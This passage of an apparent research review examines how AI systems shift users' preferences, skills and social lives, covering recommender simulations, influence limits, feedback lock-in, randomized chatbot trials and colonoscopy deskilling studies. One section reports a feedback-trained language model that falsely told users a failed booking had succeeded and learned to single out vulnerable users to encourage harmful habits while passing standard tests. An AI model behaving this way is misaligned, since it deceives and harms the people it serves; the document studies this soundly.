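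In a harder test, the researchers trained and scored recommenders using only the learned model of users, as a real developer would have to. The model still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. Its estimate of the penalized recommender's sum was close (15.15 against a true figure of 15.52), but it estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, which badly understated the problem. Forecasts of this quality could be used in a release gate to choose between two versions, but they would be weak evidence that a version shifts people by less than some fixed amount.

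Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. The data also limit forecasts of late harms, because the network can learn only the kinds of change that its records contain. If a change takes 26 weeks to appear and the records follow each person for ten, the forecast will probably miss it. A simple choice formula also may not describe how people respond to chatbots, because they don't pick a chatbot's answers from a menu.

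Some researchers now simulate users with language models instead of a learned network. In one experiment, *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 language-model agents browse a film service that recommended only action and horror. The agents came to rate those genres higher, especially after 20 pages of browsing, and generally rated very different genres lower. This reproduces a known psychological effect of repeated exposure. But the language model may have learned that effect from its training text, so the result gives little reason to trust such agents to predict a change that nobody has yet observed in people.

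### Limits on speed and on total change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting preference change directly. Under their rule of "bounded influence", a system may move people's preferences only so fast and only so far. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at time t, π the system under review and π₀ a baseline. The gap between them at time t is

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀),

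where d is some measure of distance. The system is acceptable only if Δ(t) never exceeds a limit δ and the sum of all the gaps stays within a budget B.

A made-up example shows why limiting the speed of change is not enough. Suppose a chatbot may shift its users' view of some policy by at most 0.02 standard deviations a week, compared with similar people who don't use it. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another.) If it always pushes in the same direction, the shifts add up to 52 × 0.02 = 1.04 standard deviations in a year, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 85th percentile. If the direction varies at random from week to week, most of the movement cancels out, and the typical shift after a year is 0.02 × √52, or about 0.14. The chatbot obeys the limit every week in both cases, but the steady push moves people about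 seven times as far. An optimizer that gains from a particular preference is likely to push steadily towards it, so the limit fails in the most important case.

Although Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, their formula applies it to the whole gap that has opened since the start. With δ set at 0.02, the formula would stop the steady drift in the second week, when the gap reaches 0.04. The budget, B, also adds up gaps, not movements, so a single shift of 0.02 that persists for a year uses 1.04 of the budget, while the steady drift uses about 27.6. B therefore limits how long people stay away from the baseline as well as how far they move from it. That may be sensible for a lasting harm, but a developer who wants to limit speed and total movement would need a separate limit for each.

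Using averages is a more serious weakness. If half the users move one standard deviation in one direction and half move equally far in the other, the average does not change. If 2% of users move by a full standard deviation and nobody else moves, the average changes by 0.02, which is within the weekly limit. Comparing the full distribution of preferences in each group would be more likely to reveal such changes.

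Enforcing a weekly limit would also require a large study. By Lehr's rule, detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 40,000 people per group, but after a year of steady drift at that rate, 15 per group would be enough. A small study could therefore detect the drift eventually, if the company had kept a comparison group off the chatbot the whole time.

### Choosing a baseline

All these measures compare a system's users with what those users would have been like under some baseline. One objection is that preferences change anyway and that no baseline is neutral, since even a random feed influences people. It is hard to imagine an equivalent baseline for a chatbot, because nobody would keep talking to one that answered at random.

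Carroll and colleagues accept much of this in the 2022 paper. They call the initial-preferences baseline "very crude", because people change for good reasons. Ideally, they would compare users with people who could see all the available content and decide for themselves what to make of it. They offer the random recommender as a practical approximation. A large distance from a safe shift is a reason to investigate and does not prove harm. They also use two baselines in training so that the result does not depend entirely on either. In their simulation, the choice of baseline mattered little, since both ranked the four recommenders in the same order.

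By 2024, Carroll and colleagues had become more doubtful that any baseline could determine which influence is acceptable. They compared eight possible objectives for a system whose users change, and found that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. For instance, a therapy chatbot that respected a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy thinking that the patient endorsed on the first day. A chatbot that had to match how the patient would have changed without it could not help the patient do better than that. The most cautious objective permits only changes that every version of the person would prefer to having no system, which in Bob's case means doing nothing. They conclude that someone has to make a value judgment about which influence is acceptable, and that developers should be especially careful where a baseline is hard to define.

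Kanwal and Tran reply that the baseline should depend on the setting. For a teaching system, the right comparison may be a human tutor. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. They leave open the choice of baseline and the values of δ and B.

These replies are reasonable, but they let a company choose a convenient baseline, and the most convenient is the previous version of its own product. If each update may shift users by up to 0.1 standard deviations from the previous version, ten updates in the same direction can shift them by a full standard deviation even though each update passes the check. Comparing users with a holdout group kept on the original version would reveal the total shift, whether or not that version is a good standard.

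### Evidence from language models and their users

Recommender systems choose from existing content, but a language model can write whatever earns approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model had no long-term plan to follow. In one task a booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.

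In another task, simulated users described harmful habits to a therapy chatbot. Even when only 2% of them would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The researchers designed some of the users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are. It does suggest that, in an early release stage, a product could do well on average ratings and standard tests while harming a small minority of users.

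Beliefs can also drift through a loop, in which a model learns from people whose views it has already influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI and N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate some fact. Each user gathers evidence and also consults the AI, whose estimate draws on what the users believe. Because users treat the AI as an independent source, they count their own evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. If

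(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ ≤ 1,

everyone's estimate converges on the truth. Above 1, the group becomes confident in a false answer. With 100 users, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1.

An exposure cap makes the product in the formula smaller if λ₁ stays fixed, because it reduces the number of users. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is inversely proportional to the number of users, so that number cancels out and a cap does nothing to break the loop.

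Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop by having 100 language-model agents repeatedly consult an "authority" that had learned its views from them. The agents converged on a position near one extreme on all four topics tested.

Their evidence from real people is less clear. It comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and checked whether the trend bent when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it bent downward at all three switches. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.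 They say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have started using the newer versions for different tasks without changing their minds.

A similar loop could drive groups apart. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) took pairs of identical language models and trained one model in each pair on simulated ratings from an audience of 90% Democrats, and the other on simulated ratings from an audience of 90% Republicans. They then asked both models 160 survey questions that divide the parties and were not used in training. The paired models disagreed on 12% to 41% of the questions, depending on the model family. In a smaller experiment, pooling the feedback from both audiences cut the disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. A comparison of averages would miss shifts in opposite directions.

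An earlier experiment found that political identity predicts which chatbot people choose. Törnberg and colleagues combined the two effects in a simulation and found that small initial differences between models could grow, as each model attracted like-minded users and learned from them. This happened only if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. Nobody has tested whether real users would choose between models because of differences like these.

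None of this work has followed real people's preferences over months of use and compared them with a randomized control group. Qiu and colleagues argue that AI companies are well placed to do this because they can randomize what their own users see and keep records for longer than outside researchers can.

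## Randomized trials of AI use, from ten minutes to four weeks

Few trials of AI use have lasted many months. The main randomized trials have lasted between about ten minutes and four weeks, and have measured skill without AI help, attachment to chatbots, loneliness and some beliefs. A randomized trial assigns people by chance to use an AI system, a different version of it, or none. If the groups are large enough, a later difference between them probably comes from the system rather than from differences in who chooses to use it.

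### A loss that assisted work hides

In a trial that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, high school students learned a new mathematical concept either without AI or with one of two AI tools. One tool let them hand over the practice problems completely. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) report that students with this tool did better on the practice problems than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took without AI. The other tool, a tutor designed to support students' own work, avoided part of the harm, according to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026).

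A teacher who looked only at practice scores would have concluded that the first tool helped students learn. A company would make the same mistake if it judged a study chatbot by how well students do while using it.

Liu and colleagues showed how quickly such a loss can appear. They ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first, 354 people spent about 13 minutes on fraction problems. Some had a sidebar with OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem, so they could ask for the answer. After 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems unaided. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

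This experiment has a serious flaw. After assigning people to groups, the researchers removed anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That eliminated 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because people who couldn't do fractions could still get the answers from the AI. The AI group therefore kept the kind of weak participants that the control group lost. The blogger Health Nerd (2026) calls the experiment useless for this reason in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?*, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

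Their second experiment, with 667 people, largely fixed this problem by testing everyone unaided before the AI became available. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when they removed the AI. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, or 0.20 standard deviations, but remained statistically significant. In a third experiment, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions, and the gap was 13 percentage points, or 0.42 standard deviations.

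Health Nerd's other main objection is that the AI groups skipped more questions, which the researchers scored as wrong, and that this explains nearly all of the effect. A rough check is to divide the share of problems solved by the share attempted, as in the last two columns below.

| Experiment | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control | Solved, of those attempted: AI group | Solved, of those attempted: control |
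|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | 71% | 83% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | 79% | 83% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | 83% | 90% |

On this calculation, skipping accounts for about a third to somewhat under half of each gap, so the objection is partly right. The remaining 4 points in the second experiment could be chance, but the remaining 7 in the third are harder to attribute to chance.

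Health Nerd also suggests that the control group may have secretly used ChatGPT in another window. Some people probably did, but not everyone can have, since so many in the first control group failed to solve even three of 12 problems. A more troubling possibility is that people lost interest when the researchers took away a convenient tool, as they might with a calculator, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Annoyance at losing a tool would probably pass by the next morning, but people would still lack the practice they had missed, and these experiments can't separate the two effects.

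How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference could reflect motivation. The few who had AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%, which suggests that motivation played some part. But Bastani and colleagues assigned their two tools at random and found a difference in the same direction, which makes it more likely that handing over the work causes the harm.

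### Whether a short-term loss lasts

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and say they don't know whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours. They suggest two ways the effect could build up. Once people have seen an AI finish a task in seconds, doing it themselves may feel slower and more tiring, so they turn to the AI again. People who rarely struggle with a problem may also never learn what they can manage alone. Either process could turn a small loss into a large one over months, but the experiments didn't measure either one.

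Evidence from later tests is limited. In a 2025 trial, Barcaui tested what undergraduates remembered 45 days after AI-assisted coursework. Liu and colleagues cite it as showing a lasting drop in performance. Such a drop is at least consistent with missed practice and is hard to explain by annoyance. Liu and colleagues say other evidence comes from small samples, including a trial of 52 software developers that Shen and Tamkin ran at Anthropic.

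In a widely publicized MIT experiment, researchers recruited 60 students to write short essays in 20 minutes each, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*. The most relevant test was the fourth essay, when people who had relied on ChatGPT had to write without it. Peter Attia notes that only 18 participants across all groups completed that essay. He also argues that brain activity fell among ChatGPT users in earlier sessions because they were getting better at using the tool, not because their ability to think was declining. The fourth essay's sample is too small to settle which explanation is right.

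A quick unassisted test is also a much better early signal for learners than for experts, because failing to learn a skill shows up sooner than losing one. Students who hand over their practice problems to AI never acquire the skill, and a test can show this as soon as the control group has learned something. An experienced writer has years of practice, and ten minutes with a chatbot will not undo it. The evidence of lost skill among experts, such as doctors who perform colonoscopies, comes from observing them at work, not from trials like these.

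A randomized trial with learners, though, is cheap. By Lehr's rule, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group. At the $3.40 per person that Liu and colleagues paid in their second experiment, paying both groups would cost about $2,700, and each person would take part for 15 minutes. A company could run such a trial before every major release to compare a version that gives answers with one that gives hints.

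The test would show which version leaves people less able to work alone that day. To learn whether the loss grows, the company would have to keep both groups on their assigned versions and repeat the test after a week, a month and a school term. If the gap stayed at 6 points, the loss would be small for most purposes, but if it doubled every month, the company would see the growth well before the end of the school year. No trial has yet published such a series, so the ten-minute result is a good reason to keep measuring, but it does not give a good basis for forecasting the size of a lasting loss.

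### Attachment over three and four weeks

No equally simple test exists for attachment, and researchers rely mostly on what people report. In the most detailed trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied how people respond over time to a chatbot that tries to befriend them. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to intensely warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of a "steering vector", a pattern of internal activity that makes a language model behave in a certain way. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

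In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, grew over the month. Users of the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference widened with time. Kirk and colleagues describe this as liking the chatbot less while wanting it more, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence.

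Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A three-week trial might have missed it. But the approaching end of the study may have caused the rise, which would make it weaker evidence of what would happen to someone who could keep the chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of individual participants wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal and emotional topics. The pattern is based on survey answers and is not a diagnosis, but one in 23 is about 43,000 additional people per million users, more than twice the rate of harm in the study chatbot example.

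Training on early ratings would make this problem worse. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, which is when a relationship-seeking chatbot is most appealing.

In their results, attachment did not rise steadily with the "dose", which here means how strongly the chatbot seeks a relationship, not how long anyone uses it. Attachment was highest at a moderate setting, and the warmest version put some people off. A company that toned down an extremely warm chatbot could therefore make people more attached to it. Most models released in 2025 were somewhat below the setting with the greatest effect, so making them warmer would probably increase attachment too.

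The trial found no effect on mental health from relationship-seeking itself. After four weeks, emotional and social health differed by only 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations also made little difference to most outcomes. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. This may reflect a benefit of the political conversations. Compared with a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, the political group had improved and the personal group had not changed.

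Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, studied flattery instead of friendliness. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. All three chatbots used GPT-4o.

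People normally prefer to take such problems to friends and family. Users of the affirming chatbot had a weaker preference for this than users of the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). The difference appeared early and persisted for all three weeks. Users of the affirming chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

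But they spent just as much time with other people and did not feel less understood by them. Intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong, didn't change either. So after three weeks the harm was a modest change in how people felt about their social lives, with no visible change in their behavior. The trial was too short to show whether dissatisfaction eventually leads people to withdraw.

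In a related experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the affirming one. This result supports the concern that approval is a poor measure of safety and suggests that letting users choose a chatbot's personality would not solve the problem.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues report a 28-day trial they ran with OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, using text or one of two voice modes, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized less. The trial had no comparison group without AI, so a change of season could explain both results.

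Comparing the topic groups gives firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned participants to them at random and a change of season would affect every group. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report participants' preferences for discussing personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% over the month and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, the fall was 5.4% and the rise was 9.5%. Neither preference changed much among those assigned to impersonal topics. The researchers asked only at the start and the end, so the shift could have happened in the first few days or built up gradually.

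Shi and colleagues argue that people often come to rely on AI for emotional support by accident, after using it for ordinary tasks. The trial gives this view some support, since preferences shifted even among people who weren't told to discuss personal matters. But preferences hardly changed among people assigned impersonal topics, which were the closest match to ordinary tasks.

Other measures from the same trial went the opposite way. At a given amount of daily use, people assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than those with a free choice of topic, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice users seemed to be less lonely and less dependent than text users. But this comparison also adjusts for daily minutes, and people with voice chatbots chose to talk for longer. Adjusting for something that the assignment changed weakens randomization's protection against bias,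 so these results deserve less confidence.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial designed to find a benefit. For two weeks, 296 new students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked with a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot worked no better than the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, told 404 Media that people feel better immediately after talking with a chatbot. A company that surveyed users at the end of each conversation would record that benefit but not learn that it had disappeared after two weeks.

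### Effects of one session and of many

Some of these trials measured people after a single session and again after several weeks. The table compares the AI group with the no-AI group for problem-solving. It compares affirming chatbots with neutral ones for the outcomes from Ibrahim and colleagues, and relationship-seeking chatbots with cold ones for the outcomes from Kirk and colleagues.

| Outcome | One session | Repeated use |
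|---|---|---|
| Problems solved unaided (Liu and colleagues) | 6 to 17 points lower within about 15 minutes | Not tested |
| Expected effort to feel understood by a friend, partner or relative (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 0.18 standard deviations higher | Not reported |
| Preference for people over AI as a source of advice (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Not reported | 0.19 standard deviations weaker over three weeks |
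| Intention to seek AI companionship, out of 100 (Kirk and colleagues) | No clear difference a month later | 5.8 points higher after four weeks |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious, out of 100 (Kirk and colleagues) | No clear difference a month later | 4.9 points higher after four weeks |

The last two rows are the best trial evidence that some effects depend on repeated use. A safety test built on single conversations would not detect these effects, however many people took part. However, Kirk and colleagues checked the single-session group only after a month, so one conversation may have had an effect that wore off by then. They also recruited that group separately, so comparisons between the two groups are less reliable than comparisons within each.

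If one session does little lasting harm, letting many new people briefly use a product under an exposure cap is less dangerous than the simple formula suggests, because the people at risk are those who keep using it. A company would then do better to follow a fixed group of regular users for months than to count everyone who has ever tried the product.

The consciousness result also bears on how long a chatbot can influence beliefs. Daily conversations with a friendly chatbot shifted participants' views about AI in general, though nobody tried to persuade them that AI is conscious and most still doubted it after four weeks. Mitchell and colleagues observe that research on manipulation and persuasion has concentrated on single sessions. An immediate change in opinion is informative for a release gate only if later surveys of the same people show that it lasts.

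### Taking AI away for two weeks

As more people adopt AI, it becomes harder to find participants for a comparison group that doesn't use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different team from Zhao's at Uber) therefore reversed the usual design in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by taking AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or only one. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

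About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. The gap in the daily number of social interactions widened over the two weeks. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked an AI. Working time, mood and general well-being didn't change noticeably.

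The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. When a detected effect is much smaller than the study was designed to find, the estimate is more likely than usual to be too high. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks might have expected to feel better, or made an effort to see friends because they had agreed to a challenge.

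Uneven dropout is another concern, since 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. By a rough calculation, uneven dropout could explain the whole effect only if the additional people who left the one-day group had improved by about three quarters of a standard deviation more than those who stayed, which seems unlikely. The effect is probably real for people like these participants, though its size is uncertain.

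Two weeks after the longer ban ended, 442 people answered another survey. The difference in loneliness was now 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their choices, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference had been significant on the last day of the ban.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that such effects may need more time to develop. If so, they appeared between two and four weeks after the ban began, and a trial that ended with the ban would have missed them. This is a direct, if tentative, example of onset latency in a randomized trial. But nearly 30% of participants didn't answer the follow-up survey, and the result for autonomy was borderline significant. People may also have felt more competent because they were proud of having managed without AI.

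### Length of use, daily use and dose caps

The trial's most interesting result for release limits is that loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but the benefit did not vary with how much time people spent on AI each day. Taken at face value, this weakens the case for dose caps, which limit daily use but not how many months or years people keep using AI.

If harm depended on total hours of use, as in the cumulative model described earlier, daily time and length of use would both matter, and a year at two hours a day would have the same effect as two years at one hour. The trial fits better with the idea that AI slowly replaces other habits, such as asking a colleague for advice. Asking a chatbot takes a minute or two, so a person could replace most of those conversations and still stay within a limit of half an hour a day.

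The trial does not establish that daily limits are useless. Account age was not randomized, and early adopters of ChatGPT may differ from later ones in their work, age or friendships, which could explain why giving up AI helped the early adopters more. Both measures were self-reported, and people estimate their screen time poorly. Every participant used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial provides no evidence about lighter use.

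The trial also gives some evidence that account age matters, but it does not establish that daily time matters less. The estimated influence of account age was −0.109 (p = 0.021), and that of daily time was 0.002 (p = 0.965). These figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.09 on each estimate, so the data are compatible with an influence of daily time nearly as large as that of account age. If the two estimates are on the same scale and roughly independent, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

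Fang and colleagues did find that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the four weeks lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how far to exceed the five-minute minimum, so loneliness may again have caused heavy use rather than resulted from it. The two trials also cover different ranges, since participants in the earlier one averaged 5.3 minutes a day. The difference between one minute and ten may matter more than the difference between 15 and 60, but no trial has tested this.

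What people use AI for may matter more than either measure of time. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 people a year after a five-week experiment in which some used chatbots daily for social and emotional purposes. At five weeks, dependence had not risen in either group. A year later, people who used AI to manage their feelings reported more problematic use, meaning use that was hard to control and interfered with their lives. Emotional purpose explained more of the problematic use than frequency did.

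That follow-up was observational, and the researchers first measured problematic use at the end of the year, so some people may have had the problem all along. Even so, it suggests that limiting emotional conversations might do more than limiting total minutes. It also shows why a null result at five weeks is not reassuring about the following year.

Long-standing users became less lonely during the two-week ban, so at least part of whatever AI had done to their social lives seems to be quickly reversible. That is somewhat encouraging, because in the earlier calculations a dose cap could permanently prevent a cumulative harm if the damage faded fast enough. The trial can't show how much of the effect is reversible, because nobody knows how lonely these people would have been if they had never used AI.

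In effect, the trial tested a daily limit of zero. To learn whether a less drastic limit works, researchers would have to randomly assign people to unrestricted use, half their usual time or no use for several months. If halving use gave half the benefit of stopping, the effect would be 0.05 standard deviations. By Lehr's rule, detecting that with a single survey would take 6,400 people per group, though surveying the same people repeatedly would reduce the number. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial of this size more easily than a university could.

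### Limits that the trials share

The study chatbot's harm appeared after 26 weeks, so a four-week trial would have ended 22 weeks before it appeared. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years, and the same is true of the other trials. Null results have the same limitation. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no effect on mental health, which is good evidence about the first month of use at 5 to 10 minutes a day but weak evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night.

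Participants were also volunteers, mostly adults who take paid surveys. Zhao, Wang and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may talk differently to a chatbot when they know researchers are recording the conversation. We can learn very little from the trials of attachment about children and teenagers, many of whom use chatbots for emotional support.

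Dropout was moderate in the longer trials. About 11% of participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues didn't finish, and about 16% of those with a chatbot in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues missed at least one session. A six-month trial would probably lose many more. If the people who leave are those the product harmed most or those who found it least useful, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

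Self-report is a weakness of these trials. At the follow-up, the people who had given up ChatGPT for two weeks said they were still using AI much less than the one-day group. Usage records from those willing to share them showed a difference in the same direction, but it was small and not statistically significant. Measures of behavior can help check self-reports. At the end of their study, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did so. Those who did also reported much more sadness about parting, which gives some reason to trust that survey question.

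Finally, the products change faster than trials can be completed. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose internal workings they could alter, and chose one much smaller than the leading systems of the time. If an effect comes from something chatbots have in common, such as giving answers on request or agreeing with the user, it will probably carry over to newer models, though its precise size probably won't. To learn how its current product affects people after six months, a company would have to keep that version available to a randomly chosen group for the whole period, even after everyone else had moved to a newer one.

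## What clinics, workplaces and incident counts show

Field studies can follow people for longer than four weeks, in jobs where losing a skill could hurt someone. But patients, workloads and habits also change over those months, and there is usually no unexposed group to show the effect of those changes.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

The best-known field evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centers were in a randomized trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

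The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma in colonoscopies done without AI during roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 colonoscopies after the software arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

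The result compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. The random choice of days doesn't rule out these other causes, because it separates examinations with AI from those without, and every doctor in the later period had been using AI.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, the kind the study examined, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors may have been rushed or tired. It is unclear whether their total workload rose, because the additional patients at least partly replaced people who would have come for screening.

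A change in the patients is arguably the more serious possibility. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex, alarm symptoms and whether patients were 60 or older, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they couldn't adjust fully for the mix of cases.

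The results on AI days add to the doubt. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% before it arrived, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or working conditions would lower detection rates both with and without the software. Deskilling could too, but only if it outweighed the software's help, which was about 8 percentage points in earlier trials. Budzyń and colleagues reply that those trials may have exaggerated the help, because doctors in the control groups had also been exposed to AI and may have been performing below their usual standard.

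The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centers where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good months are followed by ordinary ones.

In a published criticism summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Ahmad also argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the results, because neither the total number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The point about total adenomas is weak, because the number found fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per colonoscopy, also about a fifth, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas did stay level at about 0.06 per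 colonoscopy, but the margin of error was 0.03 in either direction, so the study could not rule out a fall of nearly half.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that experienced doctors could lose an ability in three months and suggested that they had changed their habits. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practice less of what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to other parts of the job. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with the software off. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a changed habit is probably quicker to correct than a lost skill.

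The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior." In their reply to the published letters, they described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials, a more cautious description that fits the evidence better.

If the effect is real, its onset latency was at most 15 weeks, the time from the software's arrival at the first center to the end of the data in March 2022. The study reports only one rate for that whole period, so the onset can't be dated more closely. Detection took far longer, as the result appeared in August 2025, almost three and a half years after the last examination. Specialists still disagree about the cause. In the exposure formula, a detection lag of that length would account for more than 90% of the people exposed before anyone began a repair.

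### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters wide. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

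| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

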